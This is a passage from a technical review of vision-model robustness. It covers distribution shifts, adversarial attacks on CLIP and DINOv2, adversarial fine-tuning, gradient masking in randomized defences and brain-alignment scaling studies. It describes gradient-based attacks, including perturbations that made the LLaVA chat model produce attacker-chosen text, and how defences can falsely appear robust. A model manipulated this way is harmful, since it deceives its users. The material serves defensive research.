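The next improvement came from networks that learn from images without labels or captions. *DINOv2* (2023) reports gains of 22 to 30 percentage points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch over iBOT, the best earlier network of this kind. DINOv2 also beat the best caption-trained model on ImageNet-A, but not on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

In the same comparison, web-scale data greatly improved accuracy on renditions but apparently did not help with corruptions. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned web images, scored 87.8% on ImageNet-R, against 51.0% for iBOT, which was trained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures without captions. On ImageNet-C, iBOT's mean corruption error was slightly lower (better), at 43.9 against 45.3 for OpenCLIP, even though OpenCLIP was the larger network.

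*DINOv3* (2025) compares the newer encoders, again with a linear classifier on frozen features. The DINOv3 network improved on DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, and had the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder (PE), which both learn from captioned images, scored higher than ViT-22B on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. DINOv3 was slightly behind PE on those two sets and ahead of SigLIP 2. The strongest baseline now depends on the test, and for corruptions it is DINOv3, which was trained without captions.

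These models still have weaknesses besides their vulnerability to adversarial attack. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (April 2026) applied nine ordinary alterations, such as JPEG compression, blur and noise, to images given to four CLIP and two DINOv2 models. They measured how far each alteration moved a model's output vector, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors for all versions of an image. The larger the radius, the more accuracy tended to fall.

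| Alteration | Change in CLIP's accuracy (points) | Change in DINOv2's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 |

The two columns are not a fair comparison, because CLIP classified zero-shot, while DINOv2 was a larger model and had a classifier trained on ImageNet. The ranking of the alterations is more informative. Blur and frost hurt both models most, while noise and contrast had little effect. On photographs of food, frost lowered CLIP's score by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1.

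Transformers had more stable representations than ResNets with the same training. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one, so increasing model size doesn't reliably improve stability. Liu and colleagues improved it without a biological prior by fine-tuning CLIP on only 20,000 images to give a picture and its JPEG-compressed version similar vectors. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. A biological prior meant to stabilize representations at this scale would have to improve on this result.

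### Distortions that the web does not contain

ImageNet-C has the same problem as the sketch test, since blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on unfamiliar images. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures and another that covers it with unrelated stickers. They tested 58 vision models and two multimodal chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Nineteen people classified a sample of the same images.

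Models are less accurate on the new distortions, which Li and colleagues take as part of their evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. The lower accuracy could also mean that the distortions destroy more of the picture. To check this, they fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on images with the new distortions. Its average accuracy across the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, with the largest gains on stickers (from 25% to 67%) and vertical lines (from 51% to 94%). Most of the information that had seemed lost was therefore still in the images, though the fine-tuned model may have used cues that people would not.

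The best models nevertheless matched or beat the best human observer on most of the distortions, though people still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. This is good evidence that modern models have become more robust in general and have not merely seen the older tests. But their errors had not become more human-like. Error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Whether scale makes models' internal responses more like the brain's is a separate dispute.

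### Redundancy and headroom

None of these studies added a biological prior to a large model, so they show how robust large models are without one but not whether adding one would make them more robust. A prior that helps a small network might add little to a large one for two main reasons.

A biological prior may be redundant because the pretraining data already contain the variation it was meant to handle. For instance, a V1 front end makes a network less sensitive to certain kinds of noise, but a network that has seen many noisy pictures may have learned the same thing. In that case, adding the prior doesn't improve accuracy on noisy pictures, even if the network still gets many of them wrong.

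The other is headroom, the errors left to remove. The prior may remove the same share of errors as before, but that share amounts to little in a network that makes few errors. Without extra augmentation, the EVNet front end removed about 5% of ResNet-50's errors on corrupted images, a gain of 2.8 points. ViT-22B misclassifies 16.3% of such images, so removing 5% of its errors would add about 0.8 points. Variation between training runs could easily hide a gain that small, and the front end would also have to avoid the five-point loss of clean accuracy it caused in ResNet-50.

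The two explanations make different predictions about a prior added to a large pretrained model:

| Test images | If the prior is redundant | If only headroom is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind, few errors | No gain | Small gain, same share of errors removed |
| Familiar kind, many errors | No gain | Large gain |
| Unfamiliar kind, few errors | Small gain | Small gain |
| Unfamiliar kind, many errors | Large gain | Large gain |

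Only the rows with familiar images separate the two explanations, and the difference is easiest to measure where errors are common. Very severe blur would be a suitable test because blur is common on the web but still causes many mistakes. LAION-C is a good place to look for a gain, but a gain there would not settle which explanation is right. Neither explanation predicts that a prior will make a large model worse. If that happened, it would probably be because the prior discards information the model had learned to use.

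The best available evidence, Piper and colleagues' experiment with PRIME augmentation, suggests that the front end is redundant with augmentation on corruptions. With PRIME, ResNet-50 still misclassified 47% of corrupted images, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet the share of errors removed by the front end fell to 1%. The overlap may be smaller in a web-trained model, since OpenCLIP's unremarkable score on ImageNet-C suggests that training on web images improves robustness to corruptions less than PRIME does.

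Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method could directly test whether a biological prior is redundant with the training data. Researchers would train CLIP with and without the prior, first on the full data and then on the data with blurred and noisy images removed. If the prior helped only after the removal, it and the images would be supplying the same robustness. Each training run in the original study took several days on eight graphics processors, so a university laboratory could do the four runs needed. The hard part would be finding every blurred or noisy image among 200 million.

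## Adversarial robustness after scaling, 2022–2026

The largest measured benefit of biological front ends is resistance to adversarial attacks, which is also where large models have the most room for improvement. Web-scale pretraining has made encoders much better at recognising sketches and other unfamiliar pictures, but undefended encoders still fail almost completely against attackers who can use their gradients. The main alternative to a front end is therefore adversarial training, which researchers now apply to CLIP and to classifiers with nearly 200 million parameters.

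### Large encoders without a defence

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (*Robust CLIP*, 2024) attacked a CLIP model whose image encoder is a large transformer, ViT-L/14, using two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks at ℓ∞ limits of 2/255 and 4/255. Even at the smaller limit, the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 0.0%. Its average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

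Training without captions does not prevent adversarial vulnerability. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested a small DINOv2 model whose accuracy on a set of everyday photographs fell from 94.9% to zero under PGD at 3/255. They also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, by targeting only its image encoder. Its accuracy on open-ended questions dropped from 77.1% to 51.8% under PGD and to 32.7% under the strongest attack they tried. Many applications share one frozen encoder, so a single perturbation can harm all of them.

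Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, seem to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the image changes. The fitted relationship with the number of training images N was

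attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ N

This gives about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest. Larger datasets tended to be used with larger models, so model size may explain part of the decline. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a much bigger drop, 13.4 points.

However, these "attacks" include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, geometric masks and random perturbations. None of them uses a model's gradients or limits the size of the change, so the results measure robustness to corruptions and distribution shifts, not adversarial robustness as defined here. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, but PGD reduced a smaller DINOv2 model's accuracy to zero.

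### What adversarial fine-tuning restores

Let φ(x) be CLIP's vector for an image x, and ψ(t_k) its vector for the phrase naming category k. The category's score is the cosine of the angle between them, f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)). TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, fine-tunes the image network on attacked ImageNet pictures. For a picture with label y, it minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [exp f_y(z) / Σ_k exp f_k(z)]

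The maximum is at the altered picture z that does the most damage within the limit, and training then raises the correct label's score for that picture.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this loss considers only ImageNet's 1,000 category names. It can distort the image vectors in ways that hurt recognition of anything else. Their alternative, FARE, ignores labels and text and minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

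where φ_orig is the original CLIP image network. An attacked picture must keep nearly the same vector that the original network gave the clean one, so other uses of those vectors should suffer less.

Both methods required only two passes through ImageNet. Even with ten attack steps per image, this used about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The number after each method's name in the table is the perturbation limit during fine-tuning, in units of 1/255.

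| Image network | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, 4/255 (%) | 13 other datasets, clean (%) | 13 other datasets, 2/255 (%) | 13 other datasets, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

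On the 13 other datasets, FARE-4 gains 32.4 points at the larger limit. It loses 12.0 points of clean accuracy, while TeCoA-4 loses 18.9 for about the same protection. TeCoA looks better on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, which even raises its clean accuracy there.

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. With FARE-4, accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images, but only from 87.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet-R and from 59.6% to 56.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The fine-tuning thus removes a little of the robustness to natural shift that web-scale pretraining had provided.

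The robust encoders also protect larger systems built on them. Attacks at 2/255 made LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process pictures, produce the attacker's chosen text in every trial with the original encoder and in none with any of the four fine-tuned encoders.

Newer methods differ in how much clean accuracy they lose for the robustness they gain. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 23.84 points more accuracy under attack than FARE, with a loss of 3.41 points of clean accuracy. TeCoA and FARE remain standard baselines, for example in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), which trains and tests the smaller CLIP-B/32. A biological front end for CLIP would be worth using only if it improved on these methods or added to their robustness.

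### Large classifiers trained under attack

Classifiers adversarially trained for much longer give stronger results. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, all trained on ImageNet pictures attacked at 4/255. They confirmed the scores on the same 1,000 validation images. Two of the classifiers, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101, are CNNs, and the other two are transformers.

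| Classifier | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | Clean (%) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 196.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 61.7 | 78.8 | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 74.7 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 44.5 |

The two largest classifiers are the most robust and the most accurate on clean images. The classifiers differ in more than size, since ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the others. Transformers have no clear advantage, because the 2.2-point gap between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L is small for a sample of 1,000 images. As the paper's title suggests, robust classifiers can still categorise images quite differently from people.

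More computation also helps on CIFAR-10, at the customary perturbation limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size and training data, and used the results to choose the best combination for a given computing budget. A very large CNN trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. A model with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, beating an earlier record-holder with 267 million. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, this line of work puts the ceiling near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. That ceiling is an extrapolation, well above the best measured score.

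EVResNet50, which has a simulated retina, LGN and V1, keeps 3.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of up to 4/255. Swin-L scores 59 points higher. This gap does not isolate the effect of the biological prior, because Swin-L has roughly eight times as many parameters as a ResNet-50 and trained for 300 epochs on images attacked at the same limit, whereas EVResNet50 never trained on attacked images.

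Piper and colleagues also used a different attack, 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 images rather than AutoAttack. For the four classifiers in the table, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only two to four points, so the choice of attack probably explains little of the gap. But running AutoAttack on EVResNet50 might not make the scores comparable, because the network's noise can make AutoAttack fail, as it probably did in Su and Kempe's tests of the VOneBlock.

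The front end compares much better with adversarial training when the models are of equal size. Piper and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. It averaged 31.3% accuracy over their full set of twelve attacks, against 28.3% for EVResNet50 and 30.7% for EVResNet50 with PRIME augmentation. Its clean accuracy was only 62.4%, compared with 70.4% and 72.0% for the two EVNets. However, nearly all of the front end's robustness gain came from the weaker attacks.

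That advantage in clean accuracy may not carry over to large models. Adversarially trained Swin-L scores 79.7% on clean images, more than an undefended ResNet-50. To find out whether a front end adds anything at that size, researchers would need to train Swin-L adversarially with and without one. Piper and colleagues did not combine their front end with adversarial training even on ResNet-50. The two methods could overlap heavily, since both train the later layers to be less sensitive to small changes, or the front end could remove some perturbations that adversarial training misses.

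### How noise can hide a weakness

Any such experiment must account for the front end's random noise, which changes each time the network processes an image. An attacker following the gradient computes each step under one draw of the noise, but the network then classifies the image under another. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss averaged over all draws, and a single draw gives that gradient plus a random error.

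PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. If random error in the computed gradient is much larger than the true gradient, each sign is nearly random and the steps largely cancel out. The attack fails and the network looks robust, even though a perturbation that would reliably fool it may exist within the limit.

Averaging over k independent draws corrects for this:

g = (1/k) Σ ∇L(x, η_i)

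The true gradient is the same in every term, while the random errors partly cancel, so averaging k draws shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k. Ten draws reduce it to about a third, and a hundred to a tenth.

The gradient must also pass through the noise. For the VOneBlock, this means writing a noisy response as R + √R · u, where u is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With u held fixed, the response is an ordinary function of the image, so the attacker can compute how it changes with each pixel.

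Piper and colleagues averaged ten draws at each attack step. Raising the number to 64 lowered accuracy at 1/255 only slightly, and using more than about 32 steps made little difference. Noisy gradients are therefore unlikely to explain EVResNet50's 38.8% accuracy at 1/255. However, these checks covered only 500 images and used only PGD, so a different kind of attack might still expose a weakness.

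A front end without noise can also mislead an evaluation. When Belousov and colleagues blurred attacked images before passing them to DINOv2, accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 88.6%. The attack had targeted the network without the blur, so this score is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the blur. They also tested an informed attacker against their own defence, which reduces each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over nearby pixels. They report that this defence remained effective, although the attacker had to approximate the gradient of the rounding step.

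### A defence inspired by eye movements

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that shows how badly randomness can distort a standard test. The human eye makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, which shift the image on the retina by at least the smallest distance central vision can resolve. Larger movements bring an object in and out of central vision, so the brain receives it at several levels of sharpness and colour. Microsaccades are usually thought to stop the image from fading, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust.

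Their classifier imitates this by processing an image at several resolutions at once. It copies each 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then scales the copies back to full size. It adds noise and small random changes of position, contrast and colour, then stacks the copies into one input with 12 channels instead of three.

The other half of the defence has no biological basis. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often disrupts the earlier ones less. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then does the same for each category across the classifiers. Finally, it takes the median or a near-top score for each category, so that one overconfident classifier cannot determine the result.

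Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, with no adversarial training, reached accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. These scores would have rivalled or beaten those of the best adversarially trained models of the time. Light adversarial training raised them to about 78% and 51%.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset, using attacks adapted to its randomness and combination rule.

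| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Adapted attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The network's loss around a single image had many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random choices. CrossMax also masked gradients, so the eye-movement idea does not explain the whole failure. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simple check that could have revealed the problem earlier. They altered the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

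The first version of the re-evaluation reported almost no remaining robustness, but its code had a bug that let perturbations exceed the intended limit. Fort (2025) traced the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and showed that perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times that limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. For a stronger model that used all 54 layers of its ResNet-152, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The defence therefore provides some protection, but far less than the original scores suggested and far less than large-scale adversarial training provides on CIFAR-10.

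Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the network that an altered picture of a house showed a road and that an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. But these were two chosen pictures with a short list of possible answers, so they cannot show how often attacks change what people see. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations looked meaningful. Perturbations that resemble the wrong category are thus poor evidence of robustness, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hypothesised a link between the two.

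### Are neurons harder to fool than network units?

Defences copied from biology assume that primate vision is more robust than the best artificial networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT) and searched for small image changes that would alter each site's response as much as possible. For site i with response r_i, they defined sensitivity as

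s_i(ε) = average over images of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)|

They divided this by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images, so that they could compare neurons with network units.

The researchers could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they attacked a model of it. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recorded responses, used it to design altered images, and showed these to the monkey. They then used the new responses to improve the model for the next day's images. Over six days, the perturbations became much more effective.

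The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. The gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks could be larger than measured, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients while those on the brain relied on an imperfect model. With a larger perturbation, an image from a category that a site responded to weakly could drive it to 310 spikes per second, compared with an average of 216 for the categories it responded to most strongly.

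Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accept Guo et al.'s measurements but dispute their implications for perception. They argue that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust visual system. They also assume that the monkey still recognised the altered images, in which case object category must depend on many neurons together.

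A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose the brain recognises an object by averaging the responses of n neurons. A perturbation that changes only one neuron's response by s moves the average by s/n, while one that changes every response by s in the same direction moves it by s. The effect on recognition differs by a factor of n, even though single-neuron sensitivity is the same. Guo, Lee and colleagues designed each perturbation for one site, so their main result does not show how much the whole population's response would change.

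The experiment weakens the case for neural regularization as a defence against attack, though it does not show that monkeys are as easy to fool as adversarially trained networks. A penalty that makes network units respond like individual IT sites would copy responses no more stable than those adversarial training already produces. If primate vision owes its robustness to the way many neurons work together, a network would have to copy that organisation, which recordings from a few dozen sites may not capture.

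## Whether scaling makes vision models more like primates, 2022–2026

Vision models trained on web-scale data now match or beat people on many recognition tests, but researchers have long disagreed about whether large networks become more like primate brains. Some expect this to happen without special help, because both have to recognise the same world. A biological prior would then have little to add to a large model, even for someone who cares more about human-like errors than about accuracy. Others think that large networks reach high accuracy by different means from people, and can fail where people would not. A prior might then make the models more like primates, but not necessarily more robust.

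### Scaling laws for alignment

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch to vary model size and training data separately. The networks included ResNets, vision transformers, ConvNeXts (a newer CNN design) and the recurrent CORnet-S. The training sets ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, which has 1.5 million images in 565 categories chosen to reflect objects that matter to people.

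Neural alignment is measured with a linear regression that predicts the responses of macaque neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT from a network's features. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on images left out of the fit. Behavioural alignment is how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates on 240 images. All scores are scaled so that 1 is the highest value possible for each dataset.

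They then fitted a power law to the misalignment L, which is 1 minus the alignment score:

L = E + A·X^(−α)

Here X is the amount of compute, data or parameters, and E is the misalignment that remains however large X becomes. With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

In these curves, neural alignment levels off at 0.48 out of a possible 1, while behavioural alignment keeps rising. Increasing compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises neural alignment only from 0.42 to 0.45, but behavioural alignment from 0.39 to 0.54. Halving the remaining behavioural misalignment still takes roughly 100,000 times as much compute, so the perfect score that the curve approaches is a distant extrapolation.

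Adding training data helped more than enlarging the network. The best use of ten times the compute is about five times as many training samples and a network twice as large. Scaling improved the models' match to primates least in the early visual areas V1 and V2, and most in the later area IT and in behaviour.

ResNets matched the neural recordings fairly well before any training, while transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more data to catch up. CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections imitate those in the visual cortex, led when data were scarce, but its lead faded as the training set grew, and the architectures ended up at similar levels. The gain in brain alignment from recurrence, a biological prior, therefore shrank with scale, even though the largest datasets here were far below web scale.

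The rise in behavioural alignment should be interpreted with some caution, because the score closely follows ordinary classification accuracy. On most of the distortions Geirhos and colleagues tested, greater accuracy did not make errors more human-like.

### Recordings that more accurate networks fit worse

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found a decline in neural alignment where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. They compared 135 networks with recordings from 95 IT neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but each picture's position relative to the monkey's gaze kept changing, so the neurons responded to a different part of it each time. The researchers used these responses to map which parts of each picture drove the neurons.

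The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the worse it tended to predict these maps. Transformers, extra training data, self-supervised training and adversarial training did not help. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of very accurate networks often responded to the background.

Linsley and colleagues describe the limit on current networks as a Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural fit. Such a frontier slopes downward by definition, so the slope alone is not evidence that neural fit declines as accuracy rises. Comparing individual networks is more informative. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%.

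*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) widened the comparison to three benchmarks. On each, alignment rose with accuracy up to a particular network, then levelled off or fell.

| Benchmark | What networks have to match | Network at the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, a public leaderboard | Responses of monkey IT neurons to whole images | VOneGRCNN, a recurrent CNN |
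| Spatially mapped IT recordings | Responses of monkey IT neurons to each part of an image | TResNet, a CNN designed for speed |
| ClickMe | The parts of an image that people mark as important for recognising it | An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with wider layers |

On Brain-Score, the turning point came at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses. EVA-02, a 2023 model, is more accurate than people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet. But on the spatially mapped recordings, which come from the same experiments as in the 2023 study, it did no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among networks past the turning point, neither size, architecture nor training data explained which ones fitted the neurons better.

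Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found an even clearer decline with a measure that compares only the information used to tell categories apart. For a pair of categories such as cars and planes, they identified the direction in a network's feature space that best separates the two. Each image's position along this direction shows how car-like or plane-like the network's representation of it is. They did the same with the responses of a monkey's V4 and IT neurons, then correlated the two sets of positions within each category. A high correlation means that the same cars are the most plane-like in both.

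Neural recordings are noisy, which lowers any correlation. To correct for this, they split each set of neurons or network units in half and calculate

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

where r_cross is the average correlation between halves from different observers, and r_self is the average correlation between two halves of the same observer.

Qian and colleagues found that two monkeys had a corrected correlation of 0.57 with each other. Across 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and it fell as ImageNet accuracy rose (r = −0.70). Thirteen models, including CLIP, that were pretrained on larger datasets averaged 0.24. One weakness of the study is that it always used the layer just before the network's output, whereas Brain-Score uses whichever layer fits best. In a very accurate network, that late layer may be so specialised for its training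 categories that an earlier layer would match the brain better.

### Positive results from human brain scans

The strongest support for convergence comes from a much larger survey, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 594 vision models with fMRI scans of people viewing photographs. Alignment was measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity-based comparison mentioned earlier. The correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its brain alignment was 0.53.

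A correlation of 0.53 means that accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in alignment, so the relationship is moderate. The correlations were similar for accuracy on ImageNet-R (0.52), ImageNet-Sketch (0.53) and ImageNet-A (0.46). These correlations don't show that robustness itself is related to brain alignment, because models that do well on ordinary photographs usually do well on these sets too. Shen and colleagues also followed a family of small vision models through training and found that alignment rose before accuracy did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance, but the timing alone doesn't show that these representations cause it.

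A survey of existing models cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of data or training method. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* by training versions of DINOv3 from scratch. Four versions differed in size but were trained on the same 1.7 billion images. They scored each model by the correlation between recorded fMRI responses and those predicted from the model, averaged over the cortex, including many areas that respond only weakly to pictures.

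| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Every increase in size helped, but the gains got smaller, and a fifty-fold increase added only 0.011. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, reached half its final score within about 2% of its training. These results fit a levelling-off curve, as in the scaling laws, better than a decline. The improvement with size was greatest in areas far from the early visual cortex, such as the prefrontal cortex. Only the smallest models were noticeably worse at predicting V1 and V2.

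The kind of training image also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the Large version on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the copy trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, even in V1. This is some of the best evidence that training on the right kind of images can supply part of what a biological prior is meant to build in.

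### How the studies can disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from summarising a curve with a single correlation. In an invented example, six models with accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% have alignment scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. The correlation over all six is 0.76, even though alignment falls after 70%. A positive correlation across hundreds of models is therefore compatible with a decline among the best ones. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shen's group and Linsley's 2025 study both took models from the same public library, TIMM.

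The studies also used different kinds of recordings. Those that found a plateau or a decline used electrodes in monkeys, mostly in V4 and IT. Both studies that found a steady increase used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of human fMRI scans. Because fMRI pools the activity of many neurons, it may capture broad distinctions, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, but miss the finer ones that individual neurons make. Larger models could well improve on the broad distinctions while staying the same or even getting worse on the fine ones. Averaging over the whole cortex could also produce an increase if, as Raugel and colleagues found, most of the improvement occurs outside the early visual areas.

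The choice of metric matters even with identical recordings. Gokce and Schrimpf used V4 and IT data from the same monkey experiments as Qian and colleagues. Linear regression on these data gives a plateau, while the correlation of category decisions gives a decline. A flexible regression may predict neural responses from features that matter little to the network's decisions.

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) show that an ordinary brain-alignment score may reveal little. They compared 47 image and video models with fMRI scans of ten people watching short videos. In most brain areas, very different models tied for the best score, including CLIP and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Once models reach that level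 on a benchmark, it cannot show whether larger models are more brain-like.

They therefore added a test based on how brain areas relate to one another. For a model layer, they compute its alignment score M with each of N areas:

α = [M(layer, area 1), M(layer, area 2), …, M(layer, area N)]

They compute the same list for a real brain area by replacing the model layer with one person's activity in that area and comparing it with all the areas of another person's brain. The correlation between the two lists measures how similarly the layer and the real area relate to the rest of the visual system.

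Suppose two layers both score 0.6 for V1. The first scores 0.5 for V2 and 0.2 for a late area, while the second scores 0.6 for both. The first is the better model of V1, because V1 itself resembles V2 much more than it resembles late areas, but the two layers have the same ordinary V1 score.

These lists were very similar from person to person, but no model's list matched people's lists as closely as they matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly on this test in most areas. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can predict brain activity well without working like the brain. They did not test the effect of scale, but their results make a rise or fall in ordinary alignment scores hard to interpret. When many different models are effectively tied, small differences in the recordings or the metric can change which ones rank highest.

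Some apparent gains from scale may have nothing to do with vision. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) attributes the greater similarity of larger video and language models to fMRI data to shared smoothness over time. If brain activity and a model's features both change slowly, moments close together will look alike in both. This explanation is less likely to apply to the studies by Shen and Raugel, whose participants viewed separate photographs.

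The evidence for a plateau in neural alignment is stronger than the evidence for steady convergence or a general decline. Gokce and Schrimpf controlled the training of their networks, and Raugel's gains at web scale are real but small. The declines appear mainly in monkey V4 and IT, and depend on which networks and measures researchers compare. If alignment has plateaued, a biological prior could still make large models more brain-like, but the VOneBlock experiments showed that robustness and brain alignment can change separately.

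### Does adversarial training bring models closer to the brain?

In the study by Qian and colleagues, adversarial training did not make networks more brain-like in general, even though it makes them ignore tiny changes that people also ignore. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation with the monkeys of 0.27, slightly below the 0.29 of ordinary networks. Their average correlation with one another was 0.69, so adversarial training had made different architectures more alike without bringing them closer to the monkeys.

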